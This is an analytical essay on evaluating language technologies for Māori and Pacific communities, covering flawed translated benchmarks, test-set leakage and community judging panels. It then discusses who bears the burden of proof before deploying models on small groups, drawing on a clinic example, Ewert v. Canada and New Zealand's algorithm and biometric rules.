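*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a better score hid a serious fault. Te Hiku's speech recogniser often lost the words of a second speaker in an interview. Its engineers trained a new version that handled changes of speaker better and had a lower word error rate.

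Two or three language specialists then read the transcripts alongside the engineers' figures. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* sounds like "hakarongo", but the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly. The new one sometimes split them, turning *whakamua* (forward) into the nonsensical "haka mua".

The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists would have accepted that error temporarily, because either word could be grammatical and the mistake was unlikely to upset speakers. But they would not accept a recogniser that failed on the speech of the five iwi it was meant to serve. Te Hiku held the new version back until the engineers had fixed that failure.

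Te Hiku's specialists could stop the release. If an outside company had hired them, they could have given the same warning but would not have had that power.

### What translated benchmarks miss

Many benchmarks for small languages are translations from English. FLoRes-101 has 3,001 Wikipedia sentences that professional translators put into 101 languages. FLEURS uses 2,009 of those sentences for speech. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori versions as they would assess a student's writing, and found beginners' grammar and misplaced macrons (the lines that mark long vowels). The translator had also used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight, for heavy traffic.

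The choice of subjects would have been a problem even with a better translation. Only four sentences mention Māori people, and all four are about their arrival in New Zealand around 800 years ago, so a system could get full marks without handling any text about present-day Māori life.

The recordings add another source of error. FLEURS appears to have only four Māori speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. In one 15-word passage, the speaker misreads five words. A recogniser that transcribed the speaker exactly would have a word error rate of 33%, because the reference transcript in FLEURS is the sentence the speaker was supposed to read.

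Te Hiku's recogniser got worse on FLEURS as it got better on Native Sound. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS lacks native speakers of that generation. The misreadings may also have contributed. But the recogniser may really have become worse at transcribing formal, read-aloud sentences, which would matter to someone captioning a news bulletin.

Tests written for a particular place can reveal other problems. *LIBRA* (2025) measures bias with material from New Zealand and also scores whether a model knows local words. GPT-2, an early language model, showed relatively little bias but had weak language skills. A model that doesn't recognise a word has no stereotype to repeat, so it can seem fair only because it lacks knowledge. *Language Unalignability* (2026) addresses a deeper problem, that some concepts can't be measured with cross-cultural benchmarks at all. Its case study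 is in Yami, an Indigenous language from an island off Taiwan. One of the nine models it used had no setting for Yami, so the researchers created one by copying the model's starting point for Tagalog.

### Language models in te reo Māori

In January 2026, Microsoft researchers published *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed tests of language models in te reo Māori. They further trained Google's open model Gemma 3 on equal parts of Māori web text, English text, and English text machine-translated into Māori, then compared the adapted models with the originals.

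Two of their tests, Global MMLU-Lite (general knowledge) and Belebele (reading comprehension), have four possible answers per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The average covers all their Māori tests, including translation and reasoning.

| Model | Global MMLU-Lite | Belebele | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 35.1% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Adapted, 4 billion | 47.6% | 50.7% | 48.4% |
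| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 43.5% | 47.9% | 42.8% |
| Adapted, 12 billion | 52.5% | 62.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 54.6% | 50.3% | 45.5% |

The extra training clearly helped. The smallest original model did little better than guessing on Belebele, but its adapted version had a higher average than the largest original. The two-point difference between the best scores on Global MMLU-Lite means little because the test has 400 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about five points. Stronger models have appeared since, so the table is a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 can do in Māori.

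The source of the questions also limits what the scores mean. Professional translators produced the Māori version of Global MMLU-Lite, but software translated ten of the other benchmarks. If the same software produced some of the training text, the adapted models would have been trained on its style. This cannot explain all the improvement, because scores also rose on the tests that people translated. Belebele has a different weakness, because its passages come from a later version of FLoRes, the collection whose Māori text Duncan and colleagues found to be very poor.

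In another test, GPT-5 compared pairs of answers to 1,000 reading questions and chose the one closer to a reference answer. The larger adapted model did about as well as GPT-4o. This shows its answers had roughly the right content, but a fluent speaker might still have found them unnatural.

Zamir and colleagues tested for bias and toxicity only in English. The extra Māori training cut the smaller model's score on one toxicity test from 81% to 43%, and combining the adapted model with the original raised it to 79%. They report no equivalent result for abusive or dangerous requests in Māori, although they warn that safety training in English may not carry over to other languages.

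The five decisions show how differently Te Hiku and Microsoft approached evaluation:

| Decision | Te Taumata | Microsoft's Māori tests |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Everyday and archival speech, chosen by Te Hiku | Mostly existing English benchmarks, chosen by the researchers |
| Right answer | A transcript agreed by language specialists | Usually the original answer key |
| Errors that matter most | Those affecting native speakers and northern dialect | No special weight for any kind of error |
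| Judges | Language specialists and engineers | Automatic scoring and GPT-5 |
| Control of results | Te Hiku, which keeps the test private | The researchers, who published the tests |

Microsoft worked with the government of Nunavut, a largely Inuit territory in Canada, to translate Global MMLU-Lite into Inuktitut. The acknowledgements in Microsoft's paper include no Māori body. Some of the professional translators may have been Māori, but hiring translators does not give a community control of the test.

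Researchers for the University of Waikato report *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* mostly ran older models on consumer graphics cards in Hamilton, so that no data had to go overseas. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, understood some Māori but always replied in English. After further training on material that included machine-translated prompts, it answered in Māori, but its reply to a question about the benefits of school broke down into repeating the word *momo* endlessly. The report gives sample outputs like this one rather than error rates.

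### Pacific languages and leaked test sets

Published tests of language models in Samoan and Tongan are rare. The translation benchmark FLORES-200 includes Samoan and Fijian but not Tongan, Niuean, Tokelauan or Tuvaluan. Communities that want scores for their own languages may have to test the models themselves.

*The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (2026) describes an entry in a translation competition for Tok Pisin, Bislama and Solomon Pijin, which people speak in Papua New Guinea, Vanuatu and Solomon Islands. These creoles developed from contact between English and local languages. The team tested its system on 854 general sentences per language and 300 sentences of transcribed speech, because religious and news texts dominate the available data. For Bislama and Solomon Pijin, a language model wrote the reference translations of the general sentences. A system could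 therefore score well on them by translating as that model does, whether or not speakers agreed with the translations.

The team also found that much of the competition's own test was already in its training data. Before the team filtered the data, the overlap was:

| Language | English test sentences already in the training data | Creole test sentences already in the training data |
|---|---|---|
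| Tok Pisin | 75% | 66% |
| Bislama | 95% | 8% |
| Solomon Pijin | 99% | 3% |

Test sentences can end up in a model's training data because developers collect training text from the same public sources that test writers use. Once a benchmark is online, developers may also copy its questions and answers directly. The model can then repeat a translation it has already seen, and its score overstates how well it would translate a new sentence. The risk is greater for small languages because they have little other text. The Waikato researchers, for instance, used the Māori sentences in FLEURS to train some of their models.

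Keeping a test private prevents this. Te Hiku can run Whisper and MMS on its own computers because both are free to download. If a company offered a recogniser only through its own servers, Te Hiku would have to send it the recordings. A contract could forbid the company from keeping them, but Te Hiku would find it hard to check whether the company had complied.

### A panel of twelve

Community judges are also a sample. If nine of twelve Samoan speakers find a tool's transcripts acceptable, the measured rate is 75%, but the 95% interval for all Samoan speakers runs from 47% to 91%. Even that interval assumes the organiser chose the twelve at random, which is unlikely if they all belong to one church or work for one organisation. If a fault affects one speaker in ten, a random panel of twelve has a 28% chance of including nobody it affects.

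Asking each judge to mark more transcripts gives a better estimate of the twelve judges' opinions but adds no new people to the sample. Native Sound has the same limit because it has only four speakers, however many sentences each contributes.

Larger panels are possible. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that the researchers Keegan and Eng made from less than eight hours of good recordings. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. One professional evaluator rated its naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness during development, and the researchers invited 68 fluent speakers to listen to human and synthetic speech. If 51 of 68 randomly chosen listeners approved of a voice, the approval rate would again be 75%, with an interval of 64% to 84%.

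Judges can also disagree. Suppose two people each accept 70 of 100 transcripts, and they give the same verdict on 80. Even if they had judged at random, they would have agreed on about 58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A low kappa may mean that the judges were careless, that the instructions were unclear, or that the judges speak different dialects and are both right. Te Hiku's specialists settle difficult transcripts by discussion, which gives the benchmark a single answer but can hide a real difference between dialects. An evaluator could instead keep both judgements and report results for each dialect.

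Results from different communities are hard to compare. Suppose one iwi's recogniser has a word error rate of 10% on its own test and another's has 20%. The second rate may be higher only because that test contains older recordings or more background noise. The two iwi could run the same version of Whisper on both tests. If Whisper scored 30% on the first and 60% on the second, each iwi's recogniser would make a third as many errors as Whisper on that iwi's test.

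The work is expensive, and community members often do it unpaid. If twelve people each spend a minute on each of 500 transcripts, they give 100 hours in total. The New Zealand government invested $13 million in Papa Reo, which is also planned to include New Zealand English and Pacific languages (Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). A Tokelauan community group is unlikely to have comparable funding. A company that wants to sell a product to the group could pay the judges, as long as it did not choose them or control the findings.

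### What qualitative evidence can establish

Much of the evidence from community-led evaluation consists of examples, explanations and conversations rather than rates. A single well-documented example is enough to establish that a harm exists. When Te Hiku's specialists saw "haka mua" in the transcripts, that was enough to show that the new recogniser sometimes mishandled northern speech.

Qualitative evidence can also explain how a harm arises. Te Hiku's team suspected that adding 930 hours of English speech had trained the recogniser to output "h" whenever that sound occurred. They added about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech, and the problem went away. This supports their explanation, but they made both changes together, so they could not tell which one had worked.

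A good explanation helps predict who else is at risk. In this case, that would be anyone who pronounces "wh" as "h", including people whose recordings nobody had tested. An average error rate might have missed these speakers.

Examples cannot show how common a harm is, because ten bad transcripts could come from a total of twenty or a thousand. People also tend to report unusual or upsetting errors, and specialists look hardest where they expect problems.

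An evaluator can use the examples to decide what to count. Te Hiku's specialists had noticed that the second speaker's words sometimes disappeared, so they built a 60-minute test from radio news items in which the speaker changes several times, to measure how well each version of the recogniser handled these changes. To find out how often northern speakers in general encounter the "wh" problem, Te Hiku would need recordings from a random sample of them, including people who had never complained.

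## Who bears the burden when the evidence is thin

Te Hiku held back its speech recogniser because its specialists had found a fault. For many models and small groups, nobody has found a fault, but nobody has tested enough people to rule one out. Someone has to decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

### Two rules in numbers

A permissive rule lets an organisation use a model on a group unless evidence shows that the model harms them, while a strict rule first requires evidence that any harm is below some limit.

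Suppose a clinic wants to use a model to check photographs of patients' eyes for damage from diabetes, and an error rate of 5% or more is unacceptable. If the strict rule demands 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the clinic must test the model on at least 59 members of the group, even if it makes no errors, because a model with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right just under 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Under the permissive rule, the clinic could start using the model without testing it on anyone in the group.

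The rules can still lead to different decisions after testing. Suppose the permissive rule also requires 95% confidence, but that the error rate is above 5%. The table shows how often each rule would lead to the right or wrong decision about two models, one that errs on 10% of the group and one that errs on 1%.

| Group members tested | Permissive rule: chance of keeping the 10% model | Strict rule: chance of allowing the 1% model |
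|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 87% | 0% |
| 59 | 62% | 55% |
| 181 | 19% | 96% |

With 59 people, the permissive rule stops a model only if it makes at least seven errors, while the strict rule allows none, so the two rules give opposite decisions for any result from one to six errors. With 181 people, the strict rule allows four errors, so one chance error no longer disqualifies a good model.

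For a large group, an organisation can run enough tests that the permissive and strict rules lead to the same decision about most models. For a small group, the choice of rule often determines whether a model is used. Under the permissive rule, patients bear the model's errors until they or their advocates can prove a pattern, usually without access to the records. The strict rule makes the clinic or the developer responsible for finding evidence, but patients go without the model in the meantime, even if it would have helped them.

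### Limited use with a way to stop

The clinic could instead begin with limited use. A nurse would check every result for patients from the small group, and an eye specialist would later reread the same photographs to count the model's errors. The clinic would pause the model at the third error among the first 59 patients.

This rule would pause a model with a 10% error rate about 94% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate about 2% of the time. Three errors in 59 would not prove that the true rate is above 5%, but they would be a reason to pause and investigate, which requires less evidence than a finding of harm.

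The figures depend on somebody noticing the errors. If the clinic relied on the nurse alone and she caught half of them, a 10% error rate would look like 5%, and the chance of a pause would fall to 57%. Human checks can also fail to protect people. Foodstuffs' staff approached nine misidentified shoppers despite a rule that two employees verify each match.

Patients would need redress as well. The clinic could promise a specialist appointment within a week to anyone who doubts a result, and contact everyone affected if it finds a fault. It should also decide in advance when the extra checks will end. If it planned to drop them after 181 patients, provided the model had made no more than four errors, it should judge the model only at that point, because stopping at the first good run would give a bad model several chances to pass.

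Limited use makes sense when people can find and correct errors quickly. It is much harder to justify when the person affected is in prison and the only sign of an error is that they were not paroled.

### Ewert v. Canada

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered risk tools that the federal prison service used on Indigenous prisoners without establishing that the tools worked for that group. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of the three Indigenous peoples that Canada's constitution recognises. He was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, and had spent more than 30 years in medium and maximum security.

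He challenged five tools, which score a prisoner on a fixed set of items:

- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised assesses psychopathy, but psychologists also use it to predict reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide predict violent reoffending.
- The Static-99 predicts sexual and violent reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender predicts sexual reoffending and helps staff plan treatment.

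The tools' developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The trial judge found that staff had considered results from some of the tools when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences from prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance because it was reviewing its tools. Courts then dismissed his case in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was still under way. At the later trial there was no evidence that the service had finished it. For years, the service's promise to investigate, which had no deadline, had the same effect as a rule permitting it to use the tools without validation.

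At that trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the bias was tolerable or profound. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending by Indigenous prisoners, but Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. The judge preferred Hart's evidence and ruled for Ewert in 2015, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It held that Ewert had to prove that the tools produced, or were likely to produce, false results.

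### What the court held and did not hold

Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed with that standard. Their main argument was:

1. Canada's prison statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible.
2. A risk score is information about an offender.
3. The service had known since 2000 of credible concerns about the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners.
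4. Research was feasible. The service had already studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.
5. The service did nothing to check these five.
6. It therefore broke its statutory duty.

The majority found further support in a principle in the same statute that the service must respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. They read this as a direction to pursue fairer outcomes, which sometimes requires more than identical treatment.

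The two dissenting judges rejected the second step. In their view, "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so the service only had to record the test scores correctly. They also thought Ewert should have challenged the particular decisions made with the scores, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018).

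The government had also argued that objective tests reduce the bias in staff's personal judgements. The majority replied that if the tests are useful because scientists can validate them, the service has all the more reason to validate them. They also noted that an inaccurate test might underestimate risk, which would endanger the public.

The judgment places the burden of proof between the permissive and strict rules. In practice, Ewert had to give the service a reason to doubt the tools, but he did not have to prove that they were inaccurate. The service then had to investigate. This division is sensible because a prisoner can point out that a tool lacks validation but cannot run a validation study.

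The same gap in the evidence counted against Ewert in his constitutional claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that their use had no rational connection with predicting risk, but nobody knew how large the bias was. His equality claim failed because the evidence did not establish that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment as a result. All nine judges agreed on these points.

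The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not find that the tools were biased, ban them or overturn any decision about Ewert. It said that, to keep using the tools, the service must at least research whether and how far they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, the service might have to change how it used them or stop using them. The court set no deadline, sample size or minimum accuracy.

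### What the prison service did next

The service commissioned outside researchers to review existing studies. *Too risky to use, or too risky not to* (2024) combined 91 studies of 22 tools, with data on 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others. Most tools predicted with moderate accuracy, but they were generally less accurate for Indigenous people. With that many people in the published research, the size of the population cannot explain the long absence of validation. Lee, Hanson and Blais also responded to the case. For *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals with a History of Sexual Crimes*, they assembled records of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men to test two of the newer tools.

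Researchers usually summarise such a tool by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Static-99R is a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools. *How well does the Static-99R work with Australian Aboriginal men*, from the Association for the Treatment and Prevention of Sexual Abuse, cites a 2023 analysis of several countries that put the tool's AUC at 0.73 for non-Indigenous men and 0.64 for Indigenous men. Indigenous men also had higher scores on average.

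The service also tested its own Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of the five tools in the case. Staff use the scale to help decide whether a new prisoner goes to minimum, medium or maximum security. Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023) covers 708 new admissions and 290 women who returned after losing their conditional release. The AUC for predicting incidents in prison was 0.641 for new admissions, which the service called acceptable, and 0.572 for returning women, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the companion study, *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023), the service concluded that the scale still had predictive validity for Indigenous men.

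These AUCs cannot show whether the scale exaggerates Indigenous women's risk. If staff added 20 points to every Indigenous woman's score, the women's order and the AUC would stay the same, but more of them would go to maximum security. To detect this kind of exaggeration, researchers would have to check calibration by comparing incident rates for Indigenous and other women with the same score.

Even that comparison could mislead, because staff record the incidents. Among new admissions, 91% of women the scale rated maximum security had an incident, compared with 55% of those it rated minimum security. Some of the difference may arise because women in stricter conditions are watched more closely and have more rules to break. This would be the same kind of label bias that affects health models trained on recorded treatment.

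Indigenous women have tried to bring a class action over the scale. They argue that it overstates their risk partly because it scores "street stability", which includes a prisoner's education, work, family and living arrangements before prison, all of which colonisation has affected. The government accepts that staff classify Indigenous women as higher risk than other women overall, but disputes that the scale overclassifies them. The lower court refused to certify the class action and did not decide whether the scale was valid for Indigenous women. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal (2025) gave them one more chance to have the case certified, using the evidence they had already filed.

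The service also worked with the University of Regina on plans for an Indigenous-led approach to risk assessment, but by 2024 it had no timetable for a new tool. The Correctional Service of Canada's October 2025 briefing, *Appearance before the Senate Standing Committee on National Security, Defence and Veterans*, still describes an Indigenous-informed security classification process as "ongoing work". That was more than seven years after the judgment and 25 years after Ewert's first complaint. By the start of 2026, the court's declaration had led to more research but no replacement tool.

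### New Zealand's rules

New Zealand's government launched the Algorithm Charter in July 2020. Agencies that sign it promise to manage bias, have their algorithms peer reviewed, include a Māori perspective consistent with Te Tiriti, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Each agency rates its own algorithms by the likelihood and seriousness of unintended harm, and must apply the charter when the risk is high.

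This places the burden on the agency, but also lets the agency decide when it has met that burden. For a small group, the agency may base its risk rating on a lack of evidence. An agency that has never tested a model on Tokelauans cannot know that harm to them is unlikely, yet it could rate the risk as low because nobody has reported a problem, which would have the same effect as the permissive rule.

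Te Mana Raraunga's objection that a voluntary charter is insufficient is especially strong for small groups. Agencies may have assessed their algorithms carefully in private, but they have not published completed assessments, so the people affected cannot check whether they did.

The Biometric Processing Privacy Code has legal force. The Privacy Commissioner issued it in 2025, and it took effect on 3 November that year. Organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. The code covers automated systems that recognise or categorise people by features such as their faces or voices, so it applies to supermarket face recognition but not to a model that predicts hospital readmissions.

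Before collecting biometric information, an organisation must have grounds to believe that the system is effective, that a less intrusive method would not work, and that the benefits justify the risk to privacy. In judging whether the system is proportionate, it must consider the cultural impacts and effects on Māori, which could include capturing images of moko and any higher rate of false matches. Woolworths' Auckland trial was new, so it had to meet these requirements from the start.

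The code therefore puts the burden on the organisation before it uses the system, but does not require strict proof. It sets no maximum error rate for Māori and no minimum number of Māori test cases. A retailer could consider the risk of false matches, find little evidence and decide to go ahead with safeguards. The code also allows a trial of up to six months, with one extension, to find out whether a system is effective. A trial resembles limited use, except that it could end with good evidence about shoplifting and none about accuracy for Māori.

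The foreword to the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's 2026 report on AI sets out the Crown's duty to engage with Māori, which puts a burden on the state before it adopts a system. The report also recommends group complaint procedures, which would make it easier for an iwi to challenge a system already in use, although the iwi would still have to raise the problem. To be effective, such a procedure would need a duty like the one in *Ewert*, requiring the agency to produce the figures when there is a well-founded doubt.

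New Zealand law may already contain a similar duty. The Privacy Act 2020 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate and not misleading before they use it. *Ewert* would not bind a New Zealand court, which could decide that this requirement covers risk scores, as the Canadian majority did, or prefer the dissenters' narrower reading.

### The case against strict proof

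The strongest reason not to require strict proof is that patients still face errors without a model. Suppose the model that reads eye photographs is wrong for 10% of a small group, while the clinic's staff are wrong for 30% when they work alone. The model would fail a 5% error limit, but without it the clinic would make three times as many errors. A fairer test would compare the model with the care these patients receive now.

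The delay can also be long. If the clinic sees 12 patients from the group each year, it would take about five years to test 59 and 15 years to test 181. If the model would reduce the error rate from 30% to 10%, waiting to use it would lead to about 12 extra wrong results among the first 59 patients. The clinic could shorten the delay by testing the model on old photographs or sharing results with other clinics.

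Requiring strict proof might also lead the clinic to use the model for everyone except the small group, whose members would then be the last to benefit. A regulator could prevent this by withholding the model from all patients until it had passed for every group. Developers would then have a good reason to recruit people from small groups. But testing 59 people from each of New Zealand's 180 detailed ethnic categories would take 10,620 people, and one category with too few willing members would delay the model for the whole country.

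In prisons, the alternative to a flawed tool is often staff judgement, which can be biased too. Among the Indigenous women who returned to prison in the service's study, staff set a higher security level than the scale recommended for 21% and a lower one for 12%. The proposed class action challenges such increases as well as the scale. However, the levels staff chose predicted incidents among new admissions better than the scale did, with an AUC of 0.711. Staff could see the scale's result, so this does not show how well they would do without it.

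The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the model is worse than the acceptable limit, *A* the harm from using a bad model and *B* the harm from withholding a good one. Using the model has an expected cost of *q* × *A*, and withholding it costs (1 − *q*) × *B*, so using it is better when

*q* < *B*/(*A* + *B*)

If confidence levels are read loosely as probabilities, a demand for 95% confidence makes sense when using a bad model (*A*) is 19 times as harmful as withholding a good one (*B*). That ratio might be reasonable for a tool that keeps people in maximum security, but it seems excessive for an eye test that a specialist can repeat. If using a bad model were only twice as harmful, *q* would have to be below one-third, and 22 error-free cases would be enough instead of 59.

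The clinic should not decide alone how to weigh the harm of using a bad model against the harm of going without a good one, because it may save money by using the model while patients suffer from its errors. Members of the small group face both risks. They might accept thin evidence for a model that finds eye disease early but demand much more for one that decides who gets a specialist appointment. Their agreement would not make the model more accurate, so the clinic should still give them the error counts and a way to withdraw.
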